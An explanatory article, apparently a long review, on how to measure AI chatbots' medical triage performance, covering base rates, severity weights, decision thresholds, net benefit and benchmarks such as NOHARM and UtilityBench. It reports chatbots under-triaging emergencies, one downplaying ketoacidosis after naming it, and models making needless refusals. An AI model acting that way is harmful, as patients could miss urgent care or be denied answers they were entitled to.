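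The Sydney retest of the ChatGPT Health vignettes shows this effect in real data. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues kept the original wording but removed the rules about how to answer, the six models' overall accuracy barely changed (81.4% before, 80.6% after), but under-triage of the clear emergencies rose from 16.7% to 35.4%. Only four of the 60 vignettes were clear emergencies, so this rise could lower overall accuracy by little more than one point. Some of the rise may come from how the answers were scored, but a real increase of the same size would have affected overall accuracy just as little.

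### Why don't scores carry over from vignettes to a clinic?

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of emergencies than real life does. Suppose researchers give the same two tools 400 vignettes, 100 of them emergencies, and each tool recognises these emergencies at the same rate as it recognises sepsis. A now gets 285 of the 300 milder cases and 50 of the emergencies right, while B gets 270 of the milder cases and 95 of the emergencies right.

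| | 10,000 people, 0.2% emergencies | 400 vignettes, 25% emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of tool A | 94.9% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy of tool B | 90.0% | 91.3% |
| Share of A's alarms that are correct | 2.0% | 76.9% |
| Share of B's alarms that are correct | 1.9% | 76.0% |

The ranking has reversed, although neither tool has changed. The two would tie if exactly 10% of cases were emergencies. A scores higher when the share is below 10%, and B scores higher when it is above.

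The share of alarms that are correct changes even more, from about three in four in the vignette test to about one in 50 among the 10,000 people.

In real test sets, the share of emergencies can be above or below that 10%. Emergencies made up a quarter of the vignettes in the psychiatric test and half of those in the urology test. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used 300 real messages that patients had sent to an online doctor service. Only 26 (8.7%) were emergencies, even though Zhou and Li had searched for messages with signs of one.

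Sensitivity and specificity are easier than accuracy to apply to a new clinic, because sensitivity describes only patients with emergencies and specificity only those without. A clinic can combine them with the proportion of its own patients who have emergencies to estimate how many misses and false alarms to expect. But this works only if the emergencies in the test resemble the clinic's. A tool that recognises 95% of textbook sepsis cases may miss a much larger share of emergencies when patients describe vague symptoms, such as sleeping badly and feeling a bit breathless on the stairs.

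### What does averaging equally over conditions repair?

One remedy is to calculate accuracy separately for each condition or level of urgency and then take a plain average. Tool A would score 72.5% (the average of 95% and 50%) and tool B 92.5%. These scores would be the same in the clinic and in the vignette test, and missing half the sepsis cases would lower A's score by 25 points instead of 0.1.

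That is an improvement, but the weights still don't reflect harm. Among the 10,000 people, one sepsis case now counts as much as 499 other cases because there are 499 of them for every sepsis case. If sepsis were half as common, each sepsis case would count about twice as much, although missing it would be no more dangerous. Someone has to judge separately how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

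The average also doesn't show how a tool's errors divide between missed cases and false alarms. A tool that was right for 95% of people without sepsis and 90% of those with it would also score 92.5%, but it would miss two cases and raise 499 false alarms, while B would miss one case and raise 998 false alarms.

The more categories an average accuracy covers, the less emergencies count towards it. In their psychiatric test, Weilnhammer and colleagues averaged accuracy over four levels of urgency, weighted equally. The newer Gemini Pro model scored 25.0 points higher on this average than the older one but recognised slightly fewer emergencies. The newer Claude Sonnet scored 5.4 points lower than its predecessor but recognised slightly more. The differences in emergencies may be due to chance, but if they are real, the average favoured the model that missed more emergencies in both comparisons.

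Many triage studies use a related score called macro-F1. For each level of urgency, F1 combines sensitivity with the share of the tool's answers at that level that are correct, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the levels. That share depends on the mix of cases, so macro-F1 also depends on it. Among the 10,000 people, Tool A would score 51 out of 100 and B would score 49, but in the vignette test A would score 75 and B 89.

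In the CARE-BENCH results of Hua and colleagues, a model's macro-F1 could be a poor guide to how many urgent cases it missed. With the short safety instruction, GPT-5.5 and HuatuoGPT-o1 had nearly equal scores (50.3 and 50.2), but GPT-5.5 missed five of the 51 urgent cases and HuatuoGPT-o1 missed 29. The instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 44.5 to 63.4, the highest of the 11 models, but its missed urgent cases rose from eight to 12.

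Zhou and Li found a milder version of the same problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest macro-F1 in their study (0.475, against 0.404 for GPT-4o mini). But of the 63 messages that needed a clinician's attention within 48 hours, GPT-4o mini failed to flag one as at least urgent, and Claude Haiku failed to flag eight. The two identified about the same number of emergencies (16 and 17 of 26). The reference standard is weak because two researchers set the labels and no clinician checked them.

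### Near misses and long lists

Some scoring rules accept any urgency level within one of the correct level, which can give credit for answers that could leave a patient in danger. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), five models sorted emergency department patients by urgency, and all five were within one level more than 82% of the time. Yet Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of them, put 78% of the patients who needed resuscitation one level too low. An error of one level may matter little for most patients, but these patients could be left waiting when they need immediate treatment.

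Top-k accuracy has a similar weakness. Suppose tool A also lists five possible conditions, and sepsis is on the list for 18 of the 20 people who have it. Its top-5 accuracy for sepsis is 90%, but ten of the 20 still get advice to stay at home. At least eight of those ten count as successes because their lists include sepsis, even if it comes fifth, after flu and three other mild illnesses.

A tool could get a perfect top-5 score for sepsis by putting it fifth on every list, even if it could not recognise sepsis.

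Chatbots sometimes name a danger and then play it down, as ChatGPT Health did with ketoacidosis. A top-k score can also be too harsh, since it would have penalised the Dutch GPs who sent patients to hospital without naming sepsis.

### Hundreds of responses, a handful of patients

Repeating the same case many times can make a small test look large. Suppose researchers test tool A on two sepsis vignettes, 50 times each, changing the patient's age or sex. It gets one vignette right every time and the other wrong every time, so it scores 50 out of 100, with an apparent 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. But the test included only two distinct cases, and one success out of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

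Statisticians estimate how many independent cases such a sample is worth with this formula, where *n* is the number of responses, *m* is the number per vignette and *ρ* (rho) is how strongly responses to the same vignette agree, from 0 to 1:

*Effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

For tool A, *ρ* is 1, so the 100 responses are worth 100 ÷ 50, or two, independent cases. The ChatGPT Health test had 64 responses to four emergency vignettes, which would be worth about 7.5 independent cases even if *ρ* were only 0.5.

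Weilnhammer and colleagues accounted for this in the psychiatric test, reporting a miss rate of 5.5% with a confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. If they had treated all 415 emergency responses as independent, the interval would have been much narrower, at roughly 3.7% to 8.2%. They also sent the same messages to the chatbots two more times and got nearly identical answers. Researchers can test a chatbot's consistency by repeating messages, but they need new patients to learn more about how often it is wrong.

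### How much harm do false alarms do?

A tool's sensitivity has to be weighed against its false alarms. A tool that sent all 10,000 people to hospital would have perfect sensitivity, but 9,980 of them would not need to be there. Even choosing B over A means 499 more false alarms to find nine more cases of sepsis, or about 55 for each extra case.

The most obvious harm is crowding in emergency departments, although researchers disagree about how much patients with minor problems add to it. *The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* (2007) analysed 4.1 million visits to 110 departments in Ontario. For every ten extra patients with minor problems who arrived in an eight-hour period, the other patients stayed an average of 5.4 minutes longer, which the researchers called negligible.

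Luo, Bayati and colleagues reject that conclusion in *Low-Acuity Patients Delay High-Acuity Patients in EDs*. They argue that the earlier method does not account for how a delay spreads through a queue, and estimate that each extra low-urgency patient substantially lengthens the wait for sicker ones. For example, a minor case can hold up a sicker patient's laboratory tests, and staff need time to stop one treatment and start another.

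A computer simulation of a large UK teaching hospital also found a bigger effect. Squires, Mason and colleagues (2023), in *What impact would reducing low-acuity attendance have on emergency department*, classed 20% of attendances as minor enough for care elsewhere. Removing a third of these cut the other patients' average stay from 239 to 210 minutes. Removing them all cut it to 185 minutes, but 27% of patients still stayed longer than four hours, while the target allows only 5%. Four members of staff estimated many of the model's timings, so the results are uncertain.

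The simulation's cost figures imply about 320 attendances a day, so removing a third of the minor cases would mean about seven fewer patients every eight hours. The Ontario estimate suggests this would save about 4 minutes, compared with 29 minutes in the simulation.

Suppose that the 10,000 people in the example all live near that hospital and ask their questions over four weeks. Replacing A with B would send the hospital about 18 more people a day who don't need to be there, if everyone followed the advice and none of them would have gone anyway. By the Ontario estimate, sicker patients would stay about 3 minutes longer. Based on the simulation, they would stay about 25 minutes longer, if adding patients lengthens stays as much as removing them shortens stays. The increase could be even larger, because each further group removed in the simulation saved less time than the last, which suggests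 that extra patients cause the most delay when a department is already full.

It is harder to say whether such delays cause deaths. Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department*, estimated one extra death for every 82 admitted patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours from arrival. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026) estimated one for every 69 medical patients who waited more than four hours for a bed.

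False alarms shouldn't be blamed for those deaths, because the patients were waiting for ward beds, and someone with a cold goes home without needing one. The link between waiting and death is also uncertain. Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality*, pooled 20 studies of waits for a ward bed, but the studies differed so much that the combined death rates can't establish cause and effect. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* found that crowding consistently delays assessment and treatment, but most of its evidence is also observational.

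Much over-triage does not send people to an emergency department. When ChatGPT Health over-triaged people who could have stayed at home, it told them to see a doctor, so the burden would fall mainly on GPs and on the patients, who may lose a day's work or worry unnecessarily.

### When people stop heeding warnings

False alarms can also cause missed emergencies, if people learn to ignore them. At one hospital, an early automated sepsis alert produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it, according to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*. For the next version, the team chose a threshold meant to avoid this, and the alert caught 76% of cases instead of the 80% they had aimed for. An alert that staff act on may well save more patients than a slightly more sensitive one they dismiss.

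The share of alerts that are correct depends partly on what researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of alerts were correct when researchers counted each hospital stay once. When they counted every prediction separately, only about 4% were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. They thought clinicians probably couldn't keep handling that many false alerts in routine care.

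Tools A and B are worse, with about 50 false alarms for each true one. But people at home may have less chance to tire of alerts than nurses do, because they may see one or two a year rather than dozens a week. Still, someone a chatbot has sent to hospital unnecessarily three times might ignore the fourth warning. It isn't clear how many false alarms it takes before people start ignoring warnings, or how this effect compares with the effect on hospital staff.

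Some false alarms may be avoidable without missing more emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the 15 chatbots ranked the psychiatric cases by urgency in much the same order, and differed mainly in their cutoffs between urgency levels. The researchers derived a correction for each chatbot from one set of messages, then applied it to differently worded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots recognised just as many emergencies. Because the cases were the same, we don't yet know whether the corrections would work for new patients.

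## How should errors be weighted by how serious they are?

An error should count in proportion to the harm it does. Doctors have had simple arithmetic for this since the 1970s, but it requires a severity weight, a number for how much worse one kind of error is than another. This weight is hard to choose, and the choice can change which tool looks best. Recent tests of LLMs have based their weights on expert opinion, other LLMs or the developers' own preferences rather than on patient outcomes.

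### Adding up the harm

The harm to expect from a tool is the harm from its misses plus the harm from its false alarms:

*Expected harm per user = (b₁ × m₁ × h₁) + (b₂ × m₂ × h₂) + … + (f × c)*

For each condition, *b* is the base rate, *m* is the share of cases the tool misses and *h* is the harm done by one miss. In the last term, *f* is the share of users who get a false alarm and *c* is the harm done by each one. Overall accuracy also depends on how common each condition is and how often the tool gets it wrong, but not on *h*.

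This table uses invented numbers to show how much difference *h* makes.

| Condition | Cases per 10,000 users | Share missed | Misses | Harm per miss | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 20 | 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Urinary infection | 400 | 10% | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Hay fever | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |

Sepsis accounts for 4% of the misses and 82% of the harm from them. Halving the sepsis errors would reduce this harm by 41%, although accuracy would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. Halving the hay fever errors would raise accuracy by one percentage point but reduce the harm by less than 1%.

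### When is tool B better than tool A?

In the earlier example of 10,000 users, tool A missed 10 of the 20 sepsis cases and raised 499 false alarms, while tool B missed one case and raised 998. Suppose that a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed case does *w* units. The total harm is then:

*A: 10w + 499*

*B: w + 998*

The totals are equal when 9*w* = 499, so *w* is about 55. B is the better tool if missing a case of sepsis is more than about 55 times as bad as sending someone to hospital needlessly. Below that ratio, A is better.

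The next table adds two options that need no tool at all, telling everyone to stay at home and sending everyone to hospital.

| Severity weight of a miss | Send nobody | Tool A | Tool B | Send everyone | Least harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 599 | 1,008 | 9,980 | Send nobody |
| 52 | 1,040 | 1,019 | 1,050 | 9,980 | Tool A |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,499 | 1,098 | 9,980 | Tool B |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 10,499 | 1,998 | 9,980 | Tool B |
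| 10,000 | 200,000 | 100,499 | 10,998 | 9,980 | Send everyone |

Tool A, the more accurate of the two, is the best choice only for weights between about 50 and 55. Tool B is best for weights from about 55 to about 9,000.

Whether 55 more false alarms for each extra case caught is a lot depends on how much harm a delay does. If staying at home adds one percentage point to the risk of dying from sepsis, the nine extra cases that B catches would mean 0.09 fewer deaths for 499 more false alarms, or one death prevented for about every 5,500 needless visits. If it adds ten points, B would prevent one death for about every 550. Most people would probably accept the second trade, and some might hesitate over the first. Studies of delayed sepsis treatment are too inconsistent to show whether the added risk is closer to one point or ten.

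The break-even weight also depends on who is asking:

*Break-even weight = (rise in false alarm rate × share without the condition) ÷ (fall in miss rate × share with it)*

For the 10,000 users, that is (0.05 × 0.998) ÷ (0.45 × 0.002), or 55. With the sepsis risks from the UK GP records, it is 24 for men aged 85 and over (1 in 215) and about 580 for men aged 25 to 34 (1 in 5,200). The same two tools could therefore rank differently for the two age groups, even if men in both thought a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A chatbot that knows a user's age could be more cautious with older people, although someone who dies at 30 loses more years of life.

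### The action threshold

Someone deciding about a single patient has no table of misses and false alarms, only a rough idea of the risk. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has sepsis. Going to hospital brings a benefit if they have it and does some harm if they don't, so they should go when the expected benefit is larger:

*p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm*

*p > harm ÷ (harm + benefit)*

The right-hand side of the last line is the action threshold. If going to hospital needlessly does one unit of harm and catching a case of sepsis prevents 55, the threshold is 1 ÷ 56, or about 1.8%. B sends 508 more people to hospital than A does, and nine of them have sepsis, which is also about 1.8%. Anyone who would go to hospital at a 1.8% risk of sepsis should prefer B.

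According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), two US physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, published this threshold in 1975. Their better-known paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of testing first and has two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and let the result decide.

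Pauker and Kassirer wrote about treatment, but *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that the same reasoning applies to other decisions, such as whether to refer a patient to a higher level of care. For a chatbot, the "test" might be a question about breathing or a request to count the pulse. Questions take little effort and are nearly harmless, so asking one makes sense over a wide range of risk. Once an emergency is likely enough, though, more questions only delay the patient's care.

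Every cutoff implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody chose that weight deliberately. The Dutch formula for telephone triage was tested with its alert set at a 1% risk, which treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Net benefit

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin turned the threshold into a way of scoring a whole tool, because the usual measures of accuracy ignore what happens to patients as a result. The score is called net benefit, and Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give this formula:

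*Net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)*

The last part, the threshold divided by one minus itself, is the weight given to a false alarm relative to a case caught. Vickers and colleagues use the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

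At a threshold of 1%, 99 false alarms cancel out the benefit of catching one case of sepsis. Tool A's net benefit per 10,000 users is 10 − 499 ÷ 99, or 5.0 cases, and B's is 19 − 998 ÷ 99, or 8.9. B is therefore as useful as a tool that caught about nine cases and never raised a false alarm. At a threshold of 5%, the results are −16 for A and −34 for B, so both are worse than sending nobody. Net benefit and expected harm rank the tools in the same order when their weights match.

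A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Vickers and colleagues recommend a tool if it has the highest net benefit at every threshold a reasonable person might hold. People can then agree on a tool without agreeing on a weight. If one doctor thinks a missed case of sepsis is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 1,000 times as bad, they should both choose B.

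### Weights hidden in other scores

Some scores contain severity weights that are easy to overlook. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes software that improves triage programs automatically, guided by a score made up of 85% accuracy and 15% sensitivity to emergencies. The developers added the second part because missing an emergency is much more dangerous than over-triage. A missed emergency lowers both parts of the score and a false alarm lowers only the first, so the weight works out as:

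*Implied weight = 1 + (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ÷ share of emergencies in the test*

A miss counts as much as 1.7 false alarms if a quarter of the test cases are emergencies, but as much as 89 if 0.2% are. Software tuned to this score would therefore behave very differently depending on the test, even though its developers' view of how dangerous a miss is would be the same.

A scoring rule can also give some errors zero weight. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, sorts patients into three levels of urgency. When a patient needs immediate referral, its safety score counts a recommendation of the middle level as safe and only the lowest level, treatment at the local clinic, as unsafe. Under a similar rule, all 33 of ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies would have counted as safe, because its advice was never more than one level too low.

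*ELICITED* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on triage conversations based on hospital records. The models' ranking changed depending on whether the researchers counted every under-triage error or only the larger ones.

### NOHARM

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called NOHARM to grade medical advice by the harm it could do, and they took the cases for their trial of doctors using GPT-5.4 from this benchmark. NOHARM contains 100 cases, each with ten variants that add details that shouldn't change the advice. The team compiled 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a urine test or sending the patient to an emergency department.

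Three doctors rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An automatic grader then compared each model's advice with the list.

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources, and did most of the testing in May and June 2026. Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or referral, rather than harmful recommendations.

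These figures aren't estimates of how many patients would come to harm, because no patient received the advice and few of the cases were urgent. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors had rated it that way, which lowers the rate, but the grader's strictness about unstated actions raises it.

The percentages above don't depend on severity weights, because they count only severe errors. Weights affect NOHARM's main score, which combines useful and harmful advice. A moderate error counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much.

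Wu and colleagues chose the 1:8:24 weights by trying many combinations and looking for a region where small changes in the weights barely altered the ranking of the models. From that region, they took the lowest weights that reached their target for stability. They did not base the weights on patient outcomes.

A stable ranking of models is not evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The ranking could be stable simply because models that make more severe errors also make more mild ones, in which case it would stay the same with many other weights, including badly wrong ones. Stability is still reasonable to want, since a ranking that changes when the weight goes from 24 to 25 isn't much use.

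The weights also can't be applied to a different problem. If a needless hospital visit counted as a mild error and a missed case of sepsis as a severe one, a weight of 24 would give total harms of 739 for tool A and 1,022 for tool B. Telling all 10,000 people to stay at home would score 480, the lowest of the three. Wu and colleagues don't propose using the weights this way, and they told their raters to ignore costs to the health system, which are a large part of the harm of over-triage.

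### UtilityBench

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every question its own weight instead of sorting errors into three levels. The benchmark, released in October of that year, has 15,000 questions on subjects including medicine, law and coding. Half have a definite answer, and the rest lack necessary information or contain a false premise, so the model should decline to answer or ask for clarification.

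A correct answer or a correct refusal earns one point. A needless refusal costs two points, and a wrong answer costs an amount that depends on how much harm it could do. For a question that has an answer, this leads to another action threshold:

*Answer if the chance of being right is at least (cost of a wrong answer − 2) ÷ (cost of a wrong answer + 1)*

A model should be at least 97% confident before answering the most dangerous question, where a wrong answer loses about 105 points, but even a guess is worthwhile on a typical question, where a wrong answer loses two points.

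To estimate the harm from errors, Lei and colleagues showed several LLMs four questions at a time. The LLMs picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model combined the choices from 18,750 such sets into a single scale from 0.07 to 105. As a check, 25 master's and PhD students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. The students' ranking correlated with the LLMs' at 0.71.

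The judges agreed fairly well about which errors are worse, but that doesn't show how much worse they are. The method bases the size of a difference on how consistently the judges choose one question over another, so if every judge thought one error was slightly worse than another, the scale would put them far apart. Lei and colleagues also chose the unit, setting the penalty for a wrong answer to the median question at two points, partly because of research into how people feel about losing money.

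Across the 20 models tested, higher accuracy did not reliably come with higher utility. The "all questions" column below is the average of the two columns before it.

| Model | Right on questions with an answer | Right to refuse | Right on all questions | Utility score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 68.7% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 76.8% | 0.823 |
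| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 76.4% | 71.2% | 0.668 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.7% | 87.5% | 71.1% | 0.751 |

Lei and colleagues highlight that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on questions with an answer, while Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest utility. This is weaker evidence that weighting changes the ranking than it looks, because Gemini was right more often across all the questions and would have scored higher without any weights.

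Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were right equally often, but the percentages imply that Haiku gave about 4,060 wrong answers and 260 needless refusals, while DeepSeek gave about 2,570 wrong answers and 1,760 needless refusals. DeepSeek had the higher utility because a wrong answer lowers utility more on average than a needless refusal.

Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help either. With reasoning switched on, MiMo V2.5's accuracy on questions with an answer rose from 60.5% to 73.7%, but its utility fell from 0.748 to 0.691 because it also answered many more questions it should have declined.

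The two-point penalty for a needless refusal is also a choice. The ranking hardly changed when Lei and colleagues varied the penalty between 0.5 and 4, but it changed noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16 upwards, as cautious models moved down. In triage, the nearest equivalent is the penalty for sending someone to a doctor needlessly, and people are likely to disagree even more about how large that should be.

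### Can a chatbot follow a stated weight?

A clinic that has chosen a weight might try putting it in the chatbot's instructions. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works with two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. They gave each model details of 768 women, such as age, blood glucose and body mass index, and had it class each woman's risk of developing diabetes within five years as high or low.

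The prompts stated how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, or the reverse, with ratios up to 20 to 1. A model should shift towards "high" as misses become worse and towards "low" as false alarms become worse. The researchers tried three wordings with each of the four models, and only two of the 12 combinations shifted correctly in both directions.

Both successes came from the larger models with the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction. The larger Qwen model was less likely to answer "high" when told that a missed diagnosis was 20 times as serious as an unnecessary alert than when told it was twice as serious. Even the two successes show only that the answers moved in the right direction, not that they moved by the right amount.

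The models had both pieces of information they needed but apparently failed to combine them. From the models' internal activity, Liu and colleagues could estimate each woman's risk about as well as conventional statistical models do, and could also tell which kind of error the prompt had described as worse.

This result may not apply to current chatbots. The four models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single word and no reasoning, and the study used only one set of patients, none of them facing an emergency. But the general problem may well persist. Lei and colleagues told four newer models to consider the risk of each question before answering. Utility rose clearly for DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo V2.5 but hardly at all for GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.7 Plus, and a simple hint about refusing worked better for three of the four. In CARE-BENCH, a short instruction that told models, among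 other things, to be safe made five of 11 miss more urgent cases. Neither study gave the models a numerical weight, so neither repeats the test the older models failed.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct method and applies it to several frontier models, using the ChatGPT Health vignettes. The researchers ask a model for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for its triage decision. They compare the two over many cases to estimate how much worse the model treats a miss than a false alarm. For example, a model that sends patients to hospital at a 5% risk but not at 2% acts as if a miss were between 19 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers then give the model a different weight and measure whether its decisions shift to match.

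Developers could also avoid the problem by having the model output only a probability and applying the threshold in ordinary software. This would make the weight visible and easy to change, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate. Vickers and colleagues describe a model whose predicted risks are all a tenth of their true values. It still ranks patients well, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would see a figure of 4% and decide against a biopsy.

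### Whose values should set the weight?

Patients disagree widely about how bad different outcomes are. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Some patients consider a clot and a bleed equally bad, while others would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot. Based on the same trial data, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot is above 5.9% for the first group, or above 0.3% for the second.

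*Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the balance between the two kinds of error as typically subjective, varying between clinicians as well as between patients. Yet NOHARM's severity ratings came mainly from specialists at academic hospitals, UtilityBench's costs came from LLMs, and neither team asked patients.

The argument for weighting errors by the patient's own values is that the patient bears most of the risk. A needless trip to hospital may take up one person's evening and leave another with a large bill or without a day's pay. But a false alarm can also lengthen the wait for sicker patients, whom the user has no particular reason to consider. Frightened users may also not want to go to hospital, and so understate how much they would mind a missed emergency.

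These disagreements matter only when a patient's risk is near the threshold. If reasonable thresholds for going to hospital ranged from 0.3% to 5.9%, as they do for the drug, someone with a 20% risk of sepsis should go whatever their preferences. A chatbot could ask about preferences when the risk is within the disputed range and firmly advise going to hospital when the risk is higher.

### Does harm depend on the diagnosis or the delay?

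The benefit in Pauker and Kassirer's threshold is the difference between how a sick patient does with treatment and how the same patient would do without it. If diseases are weighted by this benefit rather than by how deadly they are, even a terrible disease can have a low weight when prompt treatment changes little.

Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that prevents heart attacks but gives 1% of people an equally serious side effect. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, it is worth taking only when that risk is above 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%, even though heart attacks are just as serious.

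Triage errors should be weighted by the harm the delay causes. Motor neurone disease is far more serious than a twisted testicle, but a week's delay in diagnosing it makes little difference, whereas a patient with a twisted testicle can lose the testicle within hours. Using the death rate from sepsis as the harm of a missed case would overstate the harm caused by a chatbot's error, because many patients with sepsis die despite prompt treatment.

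The harm from a missed diagnosis can also vary greatly with the rest of the advice. A chatbot that mistakes early sepsis for flu may delay treatment by a few hours if it tells the user to go to hospital should they become confused or breathless, but by a day if it only tells them to rest. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from an error depends on what else the user knows, what alternatives they have and whether anyone can correct the error in time.

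Weighting errors by disease is practical because researchers know roughly how deadly each disease is but have few good estimates of the harm per hour of delay. Weights based on deadliness are a usable stopgap, but they will tend to be too high for diseases that often kill despite treatment and too low for those that doctors can cure if they act quickly.

### Should researchers report a single score?

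*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google released in November 2026. The benchmark sorts management plans into four grades, from acceptable to a major deviation from recommended care, without assigning numerical weights. The paper reports how many plans fall into each grade, so readers can see whether a model makes a few dangerous errors or many trivial ones. But its headline measure is the share of plans graded acceptable, which counts a minor deviation the same as a major one.

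A full breakdown of errors by severity shows which of two tools is better only if one is at least as good at every level. Otherwise, someone has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one serious one. Researchers who use a weighted score have to state that judgement openly, but readers may see only the final ranking and never learn that a different weight would have reversed it.

Reporting the break-even weight avoids much of this problem, because readers can compare it with their own view. In the ChatGPT Health vignettes with one correct answer, OpenEvidence missed 8 of 64 emergencies and over-triaged 87 of 128 mild cases, while ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and over-triaged 83 mild cases. On those counts, OpenEvidence did less harm unless over-triaging one patient is more than six times as bad as missing one emergency, which hardly anyone would claim.

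Real users have far fewer emergencies. If 1 in 500 had an emergency and half had mild complaints, OpenEvidence would be the safer choice provided a missed emergency were more than 20 times as bad as an over-triaged mild case. That is still fairly easy to accept if over-triage usually means an unnecessary appointment, but harder if it means a night in an emergency department.

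## What should a chatbot have to show before people rely on it to judge urgency?

A chatbot should have to show, for each dangerous condition separately, that people who use it go to hospital when they need to. Each condition has to be tested on at least 59 different patients with no misses, with real people typing to the chatbot, and the test has to be repeated after every update. No published study of a chatbot appears to have done all this. As of late 2026, US, UK and EU regulators don't generally require such testing for general-purpose chatbots, largely because the companies don't sell them as diagnostic tools.

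### A test that would answer the question

The researchers would first name the dangerous conditions, so that a good average couldn't hide a bad result for one of them. Each condition needs typical cases and sparse ones, in which the patient has few symptoms or describes them vaguely. These are some examples:

| Condition | Typical message | Sparse message |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Fever, fast breathing, new confusion | No fever, exhausted, "not himself" |
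| Bleed around the brain | Sudden, terrible headache and a stiff neck | Bad headache since lunch, feeling sick |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Known diabetes, vomiting, high ketones | Thirst, tiredness and stomach ache, no known diabetes |
| Heart attack | Crushing chest pain spreading to the arm | Sweating and what feels like indigestion |

A sparse test case shouldn't just be a typical case with the measurements deleted, which is how Fraile Navarro and colleagues criticise the ChatGPT Health test. They argue that a realistic patient with ketoacidosis and no blood sugar reading is someone who doesn't yet know they have diabetes, which calls for a different vignette and perhaps a different answer. Doctors should therefore reassess the right action for each sparse case without knowing the final diagnosis. If they think waiting is reasonable, the case can test safety-netting, but advice to wait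 shouldn't count as a missed emergency.

The test cases should come from real records. McKinney and colleagues recommend taking consecutive patients, which includes unclear cases as well as textbook ones. They also warn against including facts from later in a patient's care. A mention of antibiotics, for example, reveals that a doctor already suspected an infection.

The test would then have three parts, because no single method covers everything:

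- **Scripted conversations.** The chatbot can ask questions, and the answers come from a fact sheet that doctors prepared in advance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this the most important missing experiment in the field. It shows whether the chatbot asks for the decisive fact, and it is cheap enough to repeat often.
- **Volunteers acting out the cases.** Researchers randomly assign people to use the chatbot or their usual sources. The volunteers type in their own words, then say what they would do and when. The researchers score that decision rather than the chatbot's reply, so a person who reads "get seen today" and decides to sleep on it counts as a miss.
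- **A silent test with real patients.** People who contact a telephone service could describe their symptoms to the chatbot while they wait for a nurse. Nobody sees the chatbot's advice, and the nurse decides as usual. Researchers later compare the advice with what happened to each patient.

The silent test is the only safe way to include people who are having an emergency, but it needs many callers because few of them will be having one. In the Dutch telephone data, 0.9% of adults with a possible infection needed intensive care or died, so finding 59 such patients would take about 6,700 callers.

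Researchers should also test a fixed version of the model, begin every case in a new chat and run each case several times. The first run could count towards the pass mark, since a user usually asks once, and the others would show how much the advice varies.

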